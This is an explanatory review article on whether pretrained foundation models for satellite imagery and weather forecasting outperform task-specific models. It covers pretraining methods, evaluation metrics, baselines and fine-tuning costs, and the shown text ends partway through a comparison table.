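# Foundation models for Earth observation and weather forecasting: whether pretraining beats task-specific models

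## What these models are and what is claimed for them

A foundation model for Earth observation or weather is a large neural network that its developers train once on a broad archive of satellite images or past atmospheric states. Other people then adapt it to many tasks, such as outlining floods, telling maize from wheat and forecasting air pollution. Bommasani and colleagues introduced the term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). They had language models such as GPT-3 in mind and meant any model "trained on broad data" that people can adapt to "a wide range of downstream tasks". Pretraining is the general training phase, which ends before anyone has chosen the final task. The older approach is to design a task-specific model for one job and train it from scratch, starting with random weights and using only that job's data.

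Prithvi-EO-2.0, from IBM and NASA, is a typical satellite model, with up to 600 million weights. Google DeepMind's AlphaEarth Foundations is run by Google itself, which gives users the model's embeddings, vectors of numbers that summarise each 10-metre square of land. Microsoft's Aurora, with 1.3 billion weights, forecasts the atmosphere and the sea surface. The developers of all three present pretraining as the better way to build such tools. Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues (2025) worked with Aurora in *Finetuning a Weather Foundation Model with Lightweight Decoders for Unseen Physical Processes*, but thought it unclear whether the expensive pretraining of weather models brings any benefit over a task-specific model.

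### Satellite images: many pictures, few labels

Public Earth observation relies heavily on Sentinel-2, a European satellite mission. According to USGS's *Sentinel-2*, its two original satellites together cover all land surfaces every five days. The instrument records 13 bands, or slices of the spectrum, from visible light to shortwave infrared. The blue, green and red bands make an ordinary picture, and the others add information that a photograph lacks. For instance, healthy leaves reflect near-infrared light strongly, while open water reflects almost none. Images with bands beyond the visible three are called multispectral. NASA lists four of Sentinel-2's bands at a resolution of 10 metres, meaning that one pixel covers 10 metres of ground in width, six at 20 metres and three at 60.

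Clouds block all of these bands, which is a particular problem for flood mapping because the storm that caused the flood is often still overhead. The Sentinel-1 satellites instead use synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which sends out a microwave signal and records what bounces back, so it works at night and through cloud. The resulting images look nothing like photographs, and a network trained only on optical images has had no exposure to such images.

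Satellites produce far more imagery than anyone can look at, but labels are scarce. A label is the correct answer for a pixel or an image ("flooded", "oil palm"), and someone has to supply it by visiting the field or interpreting the image by eye. *AlphaEarth Foundations* (Brown, Kazmierski and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual compromise, in which trained interpreters can cover large areas if the categories stay broad, while detailed field measurements tend to exist only for small regions. The paper's set of Ethiopian crop labels has 2,530 points, and the training sample, once balanced across four crop classes, had at most 49 points per class. Labelling can also be too slow. *The Emerging Paradigm of Geospatial Foundation Models* (Cazares, 2026) gives the example of a category 5 hurricane, after which curating and labelling images of the damage could take days or weeks that response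 teams do not have.

### Weather data: the next state is the label

Weather stations, balloons, aircraft, ships and satellites leave gaps in their coverage of the atmosphere, which forecasting centres fill by data assimilation. They use a short run of a physical model to make a first estimate everywhere, then correct it with the available observations. The result, called an analysis, is a best guess at the state of the atmosphere on a regular grid at one moment. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) makes an operational analysis every six hours as the starting point for its forecasts.

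ECMWF also upgrades its system once or twice a year, so a decade of operational analyses mixes the output of many versions. A reanalysis avoids this by running one fixed version over the whole past record. ERA5, ECMWF's current reanalysis, uses the 2016 forecasting system. It gives hourly snapshots of the globe on a grid of about 31 kilometres (Hersbach, *ERA5 reanalysis now available from 1940*). Most current AI weather models trained on it (ECMWF, *Reanalysis*, 2026). ERA5's successor, ERA6, will have a 14-kilometre grid, and Hersbach, Bell and colleagues expect to publish the first years towards the end of 2027 (*ERA6 reanalysis is in production*).

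Training on such an archive requires no manual labelling, because each recorded state of the atmosphere is the correct answer for a prediction made from an earlier one. The standard procedure, which *ArchesWeatherGen* summarises, is to train a network to predict the state 6 to 24 hours ahead from the current one. To forecast further out, the user feeds each prediction back in as the next input. The years 1979 to 2017, a common training period, contain about 342,000 hourly states.

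Training data are also scarce in forecasting when the target is something other than ordinary weather. Bodnar, Bruinsma and colleagues (2024) introduced Aurora in *A Foundation Model for the Earth System* and fine-tuned it on air-quality analyses that start in October 2017, and on ocean-wave data and high-resolution (0.1°) weather analyses that go back only to 2016. The system that produces the air-quality analyses also changed repeatedly over that period, and the pandemic altered emissions. So "few labels" means few annotated points in satellite mapping and few years of data in forecasting.

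### Three claims

Corley, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) sum up the promise of these models as "cheap, easy reuse across domains" in *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models*. That phrase combines three claims, and any one of them could be true while the others are false.

Developers most often claim that a pretrained model needs fewer labels. In typical wording, *DARWIN* (2026), a paper on a foundation model for the oceans, states that users can fine-tune such a model "with minimal labelled data", which matters in a field where annotation is costly and sparse. Cazares explains that in one common form of pretraining, the network has to reconstruct hidden patches of an image from the visible ones, and can do this only by compressing the visible part into general-purpose features. The user's labels then only need to connect those features to categories such as "flooded"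 and "dry", because the network already has some representation of what a riverbank looks like. Szwarcman, Roy and colleagues (2024), in *Prithvi-EO-2.0*, claim that a pretrained model needs less data to reach similar "or even superior" performance. Brown and colleagues built AlphaEarth for cases with tens to hundreds of labelled samples. For the atmosphere, Bodnar and colleagues argue that pretraining is expensive and takes vast amounts of data but captures general dynamics, so fine-tuning usually needs little data.

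A separate claim is that adapting a pretrained model takes less time and fewer resources than building a task-specific one. Cazares calls this a "separation of duties". A large organisation does the heavy computation once, about 58,000 GPU-hours for the largest Prithvi model, and a domain expert adapts the result with a small set of private labels, which the expert never has to share. If pretraining uses *P* resources, adapting the model uses *a* per task and building a task-specific model uses *b*, the arrangement saves resources overall only if *a* is smaller than *b* and the model is adapted to more than *P*/(*b* − *a*) tasks. A user who downloads free weights can ignore *P* and compare *a* with *b*. *Enhancing Maritime Domain Awareness using Latent Space Representations* (2026) describes the approach that uses the fewest resources, which leaves the large network unchanged. The encoder,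 the part of the network that turns an image into features, processes each scene once, and small models for any number of tasks then work from the stored features.

Aurora's developers, Bodnar and colleagues, report that a small team took four to eight weeks to make each of the model's adaptations, whereas a conventional forecasting system takes several years to develop. The conventional system is a physics-based model, however, and a small neural network trained for one purpose might also take only weeks. The comparison is therefore better evidence for the speed of machine learning than for the value of pretraining. Bodnar and colleagues add that the short timeline depends on data from decades of conventional forecasting research.

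Developers also claim that pretraining helps models handle new places, sensors and conditions. Any model tends to do worse under distribution shift, when the data it is used on differ from its training data. A flood mapper trained on European rivers, for example, may do worse on the Mekong. Developers expect pretraining to reduce this drop because the pretraining archive is much wider than any one task's labels. Szwarcman and colleagues chose their images to cover every major land-cover class and 712 ecological regions in at least three locations each, with four dates per sample so that the model would learn seasonal patterns. They say the resulting model can work across resolutions and domains. Bodnar and colleagues mixed forecasts, analyses, reanalyses and climate simulations so that Aurora would learn the dynamics they share. Lehmann and colleagues think a weather foundation model should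 meet a stricter standard and encode the physical relationships between variables well enough to support predictions of quantities, such as soil moisture, that were absent from pretraining.

This claim is the hardest to define precisely, because "new" can mean slightly or very different from the training data. Prithvi was pretrained on six optical bands at 30 metres, so a radar image differs from its training data far more than an image of an unfamiliar country in those same bands does.

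### How researchers keep score

For maps, the usual measure is mean intersection over union, or mIoU. For one class, intersection over union is the number of pixels that both the map and the truth assign to the class, divided by the number that either assigns to it. Take a flood map of 100 pixels:

| | Truly flooded | Truly dry |
|---|---|---|
| Mapped as flooded | 16 | 6 |
| Mapped as dry | 4 | 74 |

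The score is 16 / (16 + 6 + 4) = 0.62 for the flooded class and 74 / (74 + 6 + 4) = 0.88 for the dry class. Their mean, the mIoU, is 0.75. Plain accuracy would be 90 per cent, which overstates how good the map is, since a map that showed no flood at all would have an accuracy of 80 per cent but an mIoU of 0.40.

The score also depends on how the classes are averaged. Weighting each class by its share of the true pixels, here 20 and 80 per cent, raises the same map's score from 0.75 to 0.83. That eight-point gap is larger than many published improvements, and Corley and colleagues list inconsistent averaging among the reasons why scores from different papers are not comparable.

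For forecasts the standard measure is root mean squared error, where lower is better:

RMSE = √(mean of *w* × (forecast − reference)²)

The mean covers all grid cells and forecast dates, and the weight *w* reflects each cell's area, since cells on a latitude–longitude grid shrink towards the poles. Because the errors are squared, one error of 4 degrees counts as much as sixteen errors of 1 degree.

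### What a fair test requires

Call the number of labelled examples *n*. The advantage of pretraining at *n* labels is then

A(*n*) = score of the pretrained model at *n* − score of the baseline at *n*

with the subtraction reversed for RMSE. The baseline is whatever model the researchers compare against. The important thing about A is that it is a curve. Suppose a pretrained model scores 0.60 with 50 labelled scenes and its rival 0.45, while with 5,000 scenes they score 0.78 and 0.80. The advantage has gone from +0.15 to −0.02, and a researcher who tests at a single value of *n* will publish one verdict or the opposite one. There is a plausible mechanism for the change of sign. When labels are few, pretrained features supply what the labels cannot. When labels are plentiful, the baseline can learn features that fit the task exactly, while the pretrained model may carry habits from another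 resolution or another set of bands, above all if its encoder stays frozen.

*First On-Orbit Demonstration of a Geospatial Foundation Model* (2025) uses a suitable design for comparing pretraining with training from scratch. The researchers trained the same network from random weights and from pretrained weights to detect clouds and floods in images from the Kanyini satellite. They used 100, 50 and 25 per cent of the labels and averaged five runs of each setup. Pretraining generally helped most with the fewest labels. In flood detection with all the labels, the pretrained encoder with a new, untrained output stage did worse than the network trained from scratch.

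A fair comparison needs to vary *n* and give both models the same labelled examples, input bands and image size, and a similar amount of tuning. The test sites should also be some distance from the training sites, because neighbouring pixels resemble one another and a model can score well simply because it trained on nearby sites. Brown and colleagues kept their sample points at least 1.28 kilometres apart.

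Forecast scores also depend on the reference used. *WeatherBench 2* (Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues, 2023), a public benchmark for global forecasts, scores ECMWF's operational forecast against ECMWF's own analysis and the AI models against ERA5. If everything were scored against ERA5, the operational forecast would show an error even at its starting time, because its starting analysis differs slightly from ERA5. AI models that start from ERA5 can also have an advantage, because ERA5's state for midnight uses observations from up to nine hours later, compared with three hours for the operational analysis. No forecaster would have had that information at the time.

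### Four baselines

The choice of baseline decides which question A(*n*) answers.

To isolate the effect of pretraining, researchers have to compare the pretrained model with the same network trained from scratch on the same data, with the same output stage, so that only the starting weights differ. This is the cleanest comparison, but the baseline is often easy to beat. A network with hundreds of millions of weights will struggle to learn from a few hundred images, and nobody with so little data would choose to train one from scratch.

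The alternative to a foundation model would be a smaller specialised network. For mapping, this is usually a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks an image to take in its context and then enlarges it to classify every pixel. Users can decide which model to pick by comparing a foundation model with a well-tuned U-Net, but this comparison does not isolate the effect of pretraining because the two models also differ in size and design.

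Comparing a geospatial model with a network pretrained on ordinary photographs tests whether the pretraining data had to come from satellites. Brown and colleagues include such a network as a control, a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled web photographs. If it did as well as a geospatial model on a task, an existing general-purpose model would be enough, and pretraining on satellite data would have added nothing there. But photographs have only three colour channels, so researchers must either drop the extra satellite bands or alter the network's first layer, and doing this badly can make the geospatial model look better than it is.

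Weather forecasting models, unlike land-cover mapping models, can be compared with physics-based systems, which step the equations of fluid flow and thermodynamics forward in time. The usual benchmark is the high-resolution version of ECMWF's Integrated Forecasting System, which has a grid of about 9 kilometres and which Rasp and colleagues describe as typically regarded as the best global system at ranges of 1 to 14 days. A model that beats it gives better forecasts, on the chosen measure, than those now in service. That is a considerable achievement, but a network trained from scratch for forecasting alone might manage it too. Bodnar and colleagues compared Aurora with operational systems and, for some tasks, with the same model trained from scratch, which is the comparison that tests pretraining.

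## How the models are pretrained

Pretraining needs a task whose answers are already in the data. With a weather archive, the obvious task is to predict the next recorded state. A satellite archive has no such obvious task, so developers make one up, and the features a network learns depend a good deal on which task they choose.

Most of the satellite models are vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches, turn each patch into a vector and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every patch's vector with information from the others, using the vectors' content to compute how much to take from each. The last layer's output vectors are the features.

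### Filling in hidden patches

The most common task is masked autoencoding, which He, Chen and colleagues developed in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (2021), working with ordinary photographs. Take a tile of 224 by 224 pixels. Cutting it into 16-pixel squares gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. The training program hides 75 per cent of them at random, so the encoder receives 49 patches and never processes the other 147. A small decoder (the part of a network that turns features into an output) then takes the features of the 49 visible patches, plus a placeholder marking the position of each hidden one, and predicts the missing pixel values. The loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is the mean squared error on the hidden patches:

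L = (1/147) × sum over hidden patches of [mean of (predicted value − true value)² within the patch]

After pretraining, developers discard the decoder and keep the encoder, which from then on receives whole images.

In Sentinel-2's 10-metre bands, one such patch is 160 metres across. To fill in a hidden stretch of river, the network has to continue the river from the visible patches. In farmland it has to infer from neighbouring fields how green the crop is likely to be. The share of hidden patches is high because neighbouring pixels are so alike that the network could fill a few gaps just by extending nearby colours. Kaiming He and colleagues measured how the hidden share affects the learned features with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the features of a frozen encoder. Its accuracy on ImageNet's photographs was 73.5 per cent with three-quarters of each image hidden and 54.6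 per cent at the worst share they tried. Hiding three-quarters also makes training about three times faster, since most of the computation is in the encoder, which processes only the visible quarter of each image.

The same experiments show that accuracy depends heavily on how the encoder is used after pretraining. He and colleagues trained a large network from scratch on ImageNet's labels, with a carefully tuned procedure, and it reached 82.5 per cent. The pretrained network reached 84.9 per cent after fine-tuning, a gain of 2.4 points on a dataset with more than a million labels. It scored nine points below the network trained from scratch when it was frozen and only a linear probe was trained on top. He and colleagues explain that an autoencoder's last layers specialise in reconstruction, which fine-tuning can undo but a linear probe cannot. A test that freezes every encoder will therefore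 tend to underrate models pretrained in this way.

Prithvi-EO-2.0 is a masked autoencoder for satellite images. Its pretraining archive holds 4.2 million samples from a product that harmonises Landsat and Sentinel-2 images to 30 metres. Each sample covers four dates, so a 224-pixel tile yields 784 patches instead of 196, and the network can use an April view of a field to fill in a hidden patch from July. That should help it identify crops, which often differ in the timing of their growth. Cazares notes that the model also receives the date and location of each image. The archive contains no radar images, and Szwarcman and colleagues left for future work a comparison with models pretrained on several kinds of sensor.

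### Matching two views of one place

Another way to pretrain is to have the network work out which two images show the same place. Fuller, Millard and Green (2023), in *CROMA*, did this with one million pairs of Sentinel-1 radar and Sentinel-2 optical images, matched in place and time. In a batch of *N* pairs, the network turns each radar image into a vector *r* and each optical image into a vector *o*, all of length one. The dot product *r·o* measures how similar two vectors are. The contrastive loss is

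L = −(1/2N) × sum over *i* of [ log( exp(*r*ᵢ·*o*ᵢ/σ) / Σⱼ exp(*r*ᵢ·*o*ⱼ/σ) ) + log( exp(*o*ᵢ·*r*ᵢ/σ) / Σⱼ exp(*o*ᵢ·*r*ⱼ/σ) ) ]

where σ, the temperature, sets how sharply the loss punishes near misses. Each fraction is the probability that the network assigns to the true partner, out of all the candidates in the batch.

Suppose there are four pairs and σ is 0.2. An optical image has a similarity of 0.9 with its own radar partner and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 with the other three radar images. The true partner's probability is then e^4.5 / (e^4.5 + e^2.5 + e^1.5 + e^0.5) = 0.83, and the image's contribution to the loss is −log 0.83 = 0.19. If the network gave all four radar images equal probability, the contribution would be log 4 = 1.39. Training lowers the loss by making the vectors of true partners more similar and those of mismatched images less similar.

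CROMA combines this task with masked autoencoding. One encoder handles radar and another optical images, with 75 per cent of the patches hidden in each, and the contrastive loss aligns their outputs. A third encoder merges the two streams, and a small decoder reconstructs the hidden patches of both sensors from the result. The two losses have equal weight. Fuller and colleagues also pretrained versions with only one loss and tested the frozen features with linear probes on land-cover tasks. Removing the contrastive loss lowered scores by 7.5 points on average, while removing reconstruction lowered them by about 3.

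The contrastive loss probably helps less after fine-tuning than these figures suggest. Fuller and colleagues also tested two small networks that other researchers had pretrained on Sentinel-2 images. One was a masked autoencoder, and the other used DINO, a method related to contrastive learning that trains a network to give matching outputs for altered versions of one image. On Canadian crop types, DINO led by 11.6 points under a linear probe (59.9 against 48.4 per cent) but by only 1.3 after fine-tuning (75.3 against 74.0).

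Contrastive learning also has a weakness, because it discards whatever the two views do not share. Optical images record what a surface is made of, and radar records its shape, roughness and electrical properties. A detail that only one sensor records does not help the network match the two images, so contrastive training does not encourage the network to keep it. Reconstruction does, which is presumably why CROMA performs better with both. The choice of pairs matters just as much. *SatlasPretrain* (Bastani, Wolters and colleagues, 2022) describes methods that pair images of one place taken at different times, so that the network learns to ignore lighting and season. This is useful for recognising airports, but mapping crops depends on seasonal change.

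A caption can also replace the second image. Cazares explains that a network trained to match images with text can then search for things a user describes in words, such as a damaged roof with a blue tarpaulin, without further training.

### One model for many sensors

CROMA has a fixed set of inputs, and so do most satellite models. The first layer of a transformer multiplies the pixel values of each patch by learned weights, one set per band, and a layer built for Prithvi's six bands has no weights for a seventh. DOFA, which Xiong, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Neural Plasticity-Inspired Multimodal Foundation Model for Earth Observation* (2024), removes this limit. A small auxiliary network takes the central wavelength of each band and generates that band's first-layer weights from it. If λ is the list of wavelengths, then

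(weights, biases) = F(λ)

and everything after the first layer is the same for all sensors. The same model can therefore accept a colour aerial photograph, a Sentinel-2 image or the output of EnMAP, a German satellite that records more than 200 narrow bands.

DOFA is pretrained by masked autoencoding on images from five sensors, over 8 million in total according to *Towards Scalable and Generalizable Earth Observation Data Mining via Foundation Model Composition* (2025). Xiong and colleagues added a second loss that pulls DOFA's features towards those of a network pretrained on ImageNet, which speeds up training. Some of what DOFA learns therefore comes from ordinary photographs.

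A model that accepts a new sensor does not necessarily do well on it. Xiong and colleagues tested DOFA on a forest dataset from Landsat 8, a satellite absent from its pretraining. They could not test the rival geospatial models, whose first layers did not fit the data. Linear probes on the two sizes of DOFA scored 45.3 and 47.4 per cent, while the same probe on a network with random, untrained weights scored 41.5. Pretraining therefore helped on the new satellite, but only by about 4 to 6 points. Conventional networks that started from ImageNet weights and were trained in full on the task scored between 53.8 and 58.0. Wavelength is also an incomplete description of a sensor, because it cannot distinguish Sentinel-1's two radar channels, which have the same wavelength but differ in the polarisation of the returning signal.

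Jakubik, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TerraMind*, instead turned every kind of data into a shared format. They first trained a separate tokenizer for each kind of image, which replaces each 16-by-16-pixel patch with a token, a single whole number from a vocabulary of about 16,000. This shrinks a Sentinel-2 patch with 12 bands, at 16 bits per value, from 49,152 bits to 14. TerraMind then receives a random selection of tokens and raw pixel patches and predicts some of the missing tokens. The loss is −log of the probability it assigns to the correct token, so random guessing over the vocabulary gives a loss of about log 16,000 = 9.7.

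The data cover radar, optical images, elevation, a vegetation index, land-use maps, captions and coordinates, aligned over nine million samples. Because tokens are selected at random, the model sometimes has to predict optical tokens from little besides radar, which gives it practice at working without an entire sensor. That should be useful for mapping floods under cloud. The main training run took six days on 32 GPUs for the base model and ten days for the large one, or roughly 4,600 and 7,700 GPU-hours. Both are a small fraction of the 58,000 GPU-hours for the largest Prithvi model, although they exclude the compute used to train the tokenizers.

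Compression on this scale loses detail. Jakubik and colleagues accept this trade-off, and it is one reason they also feed in raw pixels. Their training data also include land-use maps made by the mapping company Esri and captions that a vision-language model wrote from the colour bands. TerraMind's pretraining therefore includes something close to land-cover labels, which may help it more on land-cover tests than on tasks such as measuring road density.

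### Pretraining on existing labels

SatlasNet goes further by pretraining only on labels. Bastani and colleagues assembled 302 million labels in 137 categories, on 856,000 map tiles. Most categories come from OpenStreetMap, the volunteer-made map, and others from official land-cover maps, laser surveys and paid annotators. The labels take seven forms, including points for wind turbines, lines for roads, outlines for buildings and a number per pixel for water depth. A single encoder feeds seven output stages, one for each form, so every label helps to train the same encoder. Training on all seven forms jointly and then fine-tuning on each raised average performance by 7.1 per cent compared with training on each form alone.

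Bastani and colleagues report that pretraining on these labels raised average accuracy on seven other datasets by 18 per cent over ImageNet pretraining and by 6 per cent over the next best alternative. The comparison included self-supervised methods. The approach is appealing when the user's target resembles a category in the collection. A network that has learned to outline millions of buildings, for instance, should need few examples to learn to outline greenhouses.

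Its weakness is that it depends on what people have chosen to map. For 13 categories, including gas stations and oil wells, volunteers had missed up to a fifth of the visible objects, so the network was sometimes trained to treat a visible oil well as absent. Bastani and colleagues corrected the test set by hand but left the gaps in the training set. The high-resolution images all come from the United States, and no tile covers Antarctica.

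### What is in the archive, and how much of it

Antarctica is one example of a wider problem with underrepresented data. A pretraining loss is an average over the archive, so if one tile in a hundred shows ice, ice has about a hundredth of the influence on the network's weights. A model pretrained on an archive with little ice can still process an image of a glacier, but it may not have learned features that separate old ice from new snow. Radar images have the same problem when the archive contains few of them.

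*Scaling Laws for Geospatial Foundation Models* (Dionelis, Musto and colleagues, 2025), a study by the European Space Agency and its partners, found that adding the missing scenes also has a drawback. The researchers pretrained several networks on three Sentinel-2 archives. The 0.5-terabyte archive shows only land, with one image per season for each location. The 2-terabyte archive also shows only land, and the 23-terabyte archive adds oceans and ice. The networks had 44 million to 300 million weights and included U-Nets, vision transformers and Mamba models, a newer design that needs less computation on large images. Most of the U-Nets were pretrained to reconstruct images and guess their locations, so they are not the usual task-specific baseline.

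Dionelis and colleagues then fine-tuned the networks on PhilEO Bench, a set of three tasks: estimating the share of each pixel covered by buildings, estimating the share covered by roads, and sorting pixels into 11 land-cover classes. They varied the number of labelled samples per country, across six countries. The table gives some of the results.

| What changed | Task and labels per country | Before | After |
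|---|---|---|---|
| 44-million U-Net, archive from 0.5 to 23 TB | Roads, error, 100 labels | 0.071 | 0.067 |
| 44-million U-Net, archive from 0.5 to 2 TB | Land cover, accuracy, 100 labels | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| 44-million U-Net, archive from 0.5 to 23 TB | Land cover, accuracy, 100 labels | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| U-Net from 44 to 200 million weights, 2 TB archive | Buildings, error, 50 labels | 0.099 | 0.077 |

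Pretraining on an archive 46 times larger cut the error on roads by 5.6 per cent, and Dionelis and colleagues allow for 3 per cent variability when they rank models. The larger archives gave worse results on land cover. Their explanation is that the small archive samples all four seasons evenly, while the larger ones hold images from random moments over a decade. A larger U-Net helped more in the case shown, cutting the error on buildings by 22 per cent, but it needs 14 times the computation per image. The biggest archive helped mostly when there were fewer than about 500 labelled samples, and its gains shrank as labels were added.

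The archives differ in content as well as volume, so the study shows less about the effect of size than its title suggests. It does not show how well a model pretrained on 23 terabytes of evenly sampled seasonal land images would have performed. The smallest archive also comes from the same project as the benchmark, which may favor models pretrained on it. Fuller and colleagues found such an advantage for SatMAE, an earlier masked autoencoder, which beat CROMA only when fine-tuned on the dataset that had supplied SatMAE's pretraining images.

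Results were mixed across network types. With 23 terabytes of pretraining data, a 100-million-weight transformer did better than the small U-Net on land cover (0.63 against 0.60 with 500 labels per country) but worse on roads (0.071 against 0.067 with 100 labels per country). TerraMind's large version did best on land cover, at 70 per cent with 500 labels, but the 44-million-weight U-Net pretrained on the smallest archive reached 68 per cent. Dionelis and colleagues credit TerraMind's lead to its extra kinds of data. It had little advantage on roads and buildings, which fits the suspicion that the land-use maps were responsible. The clearest evidence for pretraining is that the 44-million-weight U-Net pretrained on 0.5 terabytes beat the same network trained from scratch at every number of labels.

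### Weather models, where pretraining is already forecasting

Weather models are pretrained on forecasting, which is useful in itself, unlike filling in hidden patches. A pretrained weather model can therefore make useful forecasts before anyone adapts it. The question for weather models is whether learning to forecast wind, temperature and pressure also helps with other tasks, such as predicting air pollution.

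Aurora receives two states of the atmosphere six hours apart and predicts the state six hours after the second. In pretraining, a state covers nine variables. Four describe the surface: temperature, air pressure at sea level and the two components of the wind. Five describe the air above it, at up to 13 pressure levels: temperature, humidity, the two wind components and geopotential, which gives the height of a pressure level. That makes up to 4 + 5 × 13 = 69 global maps, each with about a million grid points at a resolution of 0.25 degrees, or 28 kilometres at the equator.

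Bodnar and colleagues built the model from an encoder, a processor and a decoder. The encoder cuts each map into patches of 4 by 4 grid points and converts them with weights specific to each variable. It then compresses any number of pressure levels into three, plus one for the surface, and adds the patch's position, area and time, so one network can learn from datasets with different levels and resolutions. The processor, which holds most of the weights, moves this compressed state forward in time. It is a 48-layer transformer that works at three scales, from fine to coarse and back. Each patch exchanges information only with its neighbourhood, and the neighbourhoods shift from layer to layer so that information can spread. The decoder reverses the encoder's steps and returns maps of the predicted state.

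The loss is a weighted mean absolute error:

L = γ / (4 + 5) × [ ¼ × sum over surface variables of *w* × mean |forecast − truth| + sum over upper-air variables of mean (*w* × |forecast − truth|) ]

Here *w* is a weight for each variable, and for each level in the upper air, while γ reflects how much Bodnar and colleagues trust the dataset. γ is 2.0 for ERA5 and 1.5 for the US weather service's operational analyses. An absolute error penalizes one large miss less than RMSE does.

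Pretraining the full 1.3-billion-weight Aurora model took 150,000 steps on 32 GPUs, or about two and a half weeks. At one example per GPU per step, that is 4.8 million examples, fewer than half of the 11 million snapshots in the archive. The archive's ten datasets take up 1,268 terabytes, of which ERA5 accounts for only 8 per cent. About three-quarters of the volume is ensemble forecasts, which weather centres produce by running a physical model many times from slightly different starting points. Aurora therefore learns about the atmosphere largely from other models' simulations, and it may learn their errors along with their physics.

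None of the ten pretraining datasets contains pollution or wave variables. Pretraining can still reasonably be expected to help with both, because wind carries smoke and raises waves. But the model must learn how sunlight breaks down nitrogen dioxide, and when traffic is heaviest, from the much smaller fine-tuning data. Bodnar and colleagues nevertheless report large gains on air quality over training from scratch.

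ClimaX, which researchers at Microsoft and the University of California, Los Angeles, released in 2023, separates simulation from observation more sharply, with pretraining only on climate simulations and fine-tuning on ERA5. During pretraining it forecasts at random lead times from six hours to a week, whereas Aurora always forecasts six hours ahead. Simulations are plentiful and can cover climates that the observed record does not, but they do not reproduce the weather of any particular day, and they have systematic biases that fine-tuning on ERA5 has to correct. Aurora's encoder builds on ClimaX's method of merging a variable number of inputs.

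Prithvi WxC, from IBM and NASA, shares a name with the satellite model but is a separate network for the atmosphere. *Task-Adaptive Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Weather Foundation Models* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives its size as 2.3 billion weights and its inputs as 160 variables, counting each atmospheric level separately, compared with 69 for Aurora. Prithvi WxC's pretraining combines the masking used for satellite models with the forecasting used for weather models. The training program hides part of the atmospheric state, and the network has to produce the complete state at a later time. Forecasting teaches the network how weather develops, while filling in the hidden parts teaches it how variables and regions constrain one another at a single moment. The masking ought to help when the input is incomplete or the task is to sharpen a coarse map. The larger set of variables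 also makes it more likely that a new task uses variables the model was pretrained on.

Resolution may limit all of these models. Cao and colleagues point out that changing the grid spacing of weather data also changes which physical processes the data capture. A 5.6-degree grid, with cells about 600 kilometres wide, captures only the large-scale flow, while finer grids begin to capture the effects of rising air in storms. A network pretrained on coarse data therefore has to learn those processes in fine-tuning.

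Time steps raise a similar difficulty. Some pollutants follow a daily cycle, and a model that takes two states six hours apart has no input from the same hour on the previous day. Aurora's team therefore pretrained a second version with a 12-hour time step for air quality, so even Aurora did not use a single pretraining run for every task. The second run took another 80,500 training steps, or about a week and a half.

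## How a pretrained model is adapted, and what that costs

Pretraining produces an encoder that is not yet connected to a task. Adaptation connects it using the task's labels, and the methods differ mainly in which weights they change. Changing more weights lets the model fit the task more closely, but it takes more memory and increases the risk of overfitting when labels are few. The effect on training time is less obvious, because time depends heavily on how much of the network each training step runs through.

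### Working from frozen features

A nearest-neighbour classifier needs no training. The user runs every labelled image through the frozen encoder and stores the resulting vectors. A new image then gets the most common label among, say, the 20 stored vectors closest to its own. This works only if the encoder gives similar images similar vectors.

A linear probe learns a little more. From the feature vector *h* it computes a score for each class,

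score = *w·h* + *b*

and picks the class with the highest score. With 768 features and ten crop types, that makes 10 × (768 + 1) = 7,690 weights to train. Marti Escofet, Blumenstiel and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tune Smarter, Not Harder*, tried this on five satellite datasets with the 300-million-weight version of Prithvi-EO-2.0. On floods the probe reached an mIoU of 88.1 per cent, two points below full fine-tuning. On cashew plantations in Benin, where the classes include well-managed and poorly managed plantations, it reached 27.3 per cent against 80.6. The probe can also change which encoder looks better, since Clay, another satellite model, beat Prithvi by a point here and trailed it under the other methods.

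Most mapping work adds a larger decoder that combines features from several layers of the frozen encoder to recover fine detail. *Now We Know?* (Schindlegger, Bounegta and colleagues, 2026) compared TerraMind and THOR, two models funded by the European Space Agency, on ten uses from floods to sea ice. Patch size and decoder type explained more of the variation in scores than the choice between the two models.

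Even with the encoder frozen, the part left to train can be large. In *Shaping Fine-Tuning of Geospatial Foundation Models*, Castiglioni, Isla and colleagues mapped French crops with a decoder of 47 million weights on top of CROMA. They compared it with U-TAE, a task-specific network designed for series of satellite images, which has 1.1 million weights in total. With all the labels and 35 images per site, U-TAE scored 59.0 and the frozen CROMA 56.7. CROMA reached 61.1 when they trained its encoder too, at a tenth of the decoder's learning rate (the size of each correction during training). For a second encoder, pretrained with DINO, equal rates worked better than a tenth, so users have to tune this ratio too.

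### LoRA and full fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning continues to train every weight of the encoder on the new task. The user then has to store a complete copy of the model for each task. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and learns a compact correction to them. Shibli, Nascetti and Ban (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptation of Geospatial Foundation Models for Wildfire Mapping Using Sentinel-2 Data*, write the adapted layer as

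W′ = W + α*BA*

where W is the frozen weight matrix, α a fixed scaling factor, and *A* and *B* two thin matrices that training adjusts. *A* has *r* rows and *B* has *r* columns, and *r* is the rank. Training usually starts with *B* at zero, so the adapted layer begins as an exact copy of the pretrained one.

A layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs has 768 × 768 = 589,824 weights in *W*. At rank 8, *A* and *B* have 8 × 768 = 6,144 weights each, so LoRA trains 12,288 weights, about 2 per cent of the number in *W*. However, the correction can change the layer's output in at most eight independent directions.

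Shibli and colleagues added 442,368 adapter weights to TerraMind's encoder, equal to 0.5 per cent of the encoder's size. At four bytes per weight, the adapters take up 1.8 megabytes and the encoder 344, so one server could hold a single frozen encoder and swap adapters for different regions. But the researchers also trained a decoder of about 15 million weights, which brought the trained share of the whole network to 15 per cent.

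Marti Escofet and colleagues compared the methods under more controlled conditions. They searched for the best learning rate separately for each combination of model, method and dataset, then ran each combination five times. The foundation model had a one-layer decoder in every run.

| Method, with Prithvi-EO-2.0 (300 million weights) unless stated | Encoder weights trained | GPU memory | Floods, mIoU | Cashew, mIoU | Mean of five datasets |
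|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | none | 3.6 GB | 88.1 | 27.3 | 51.6 |
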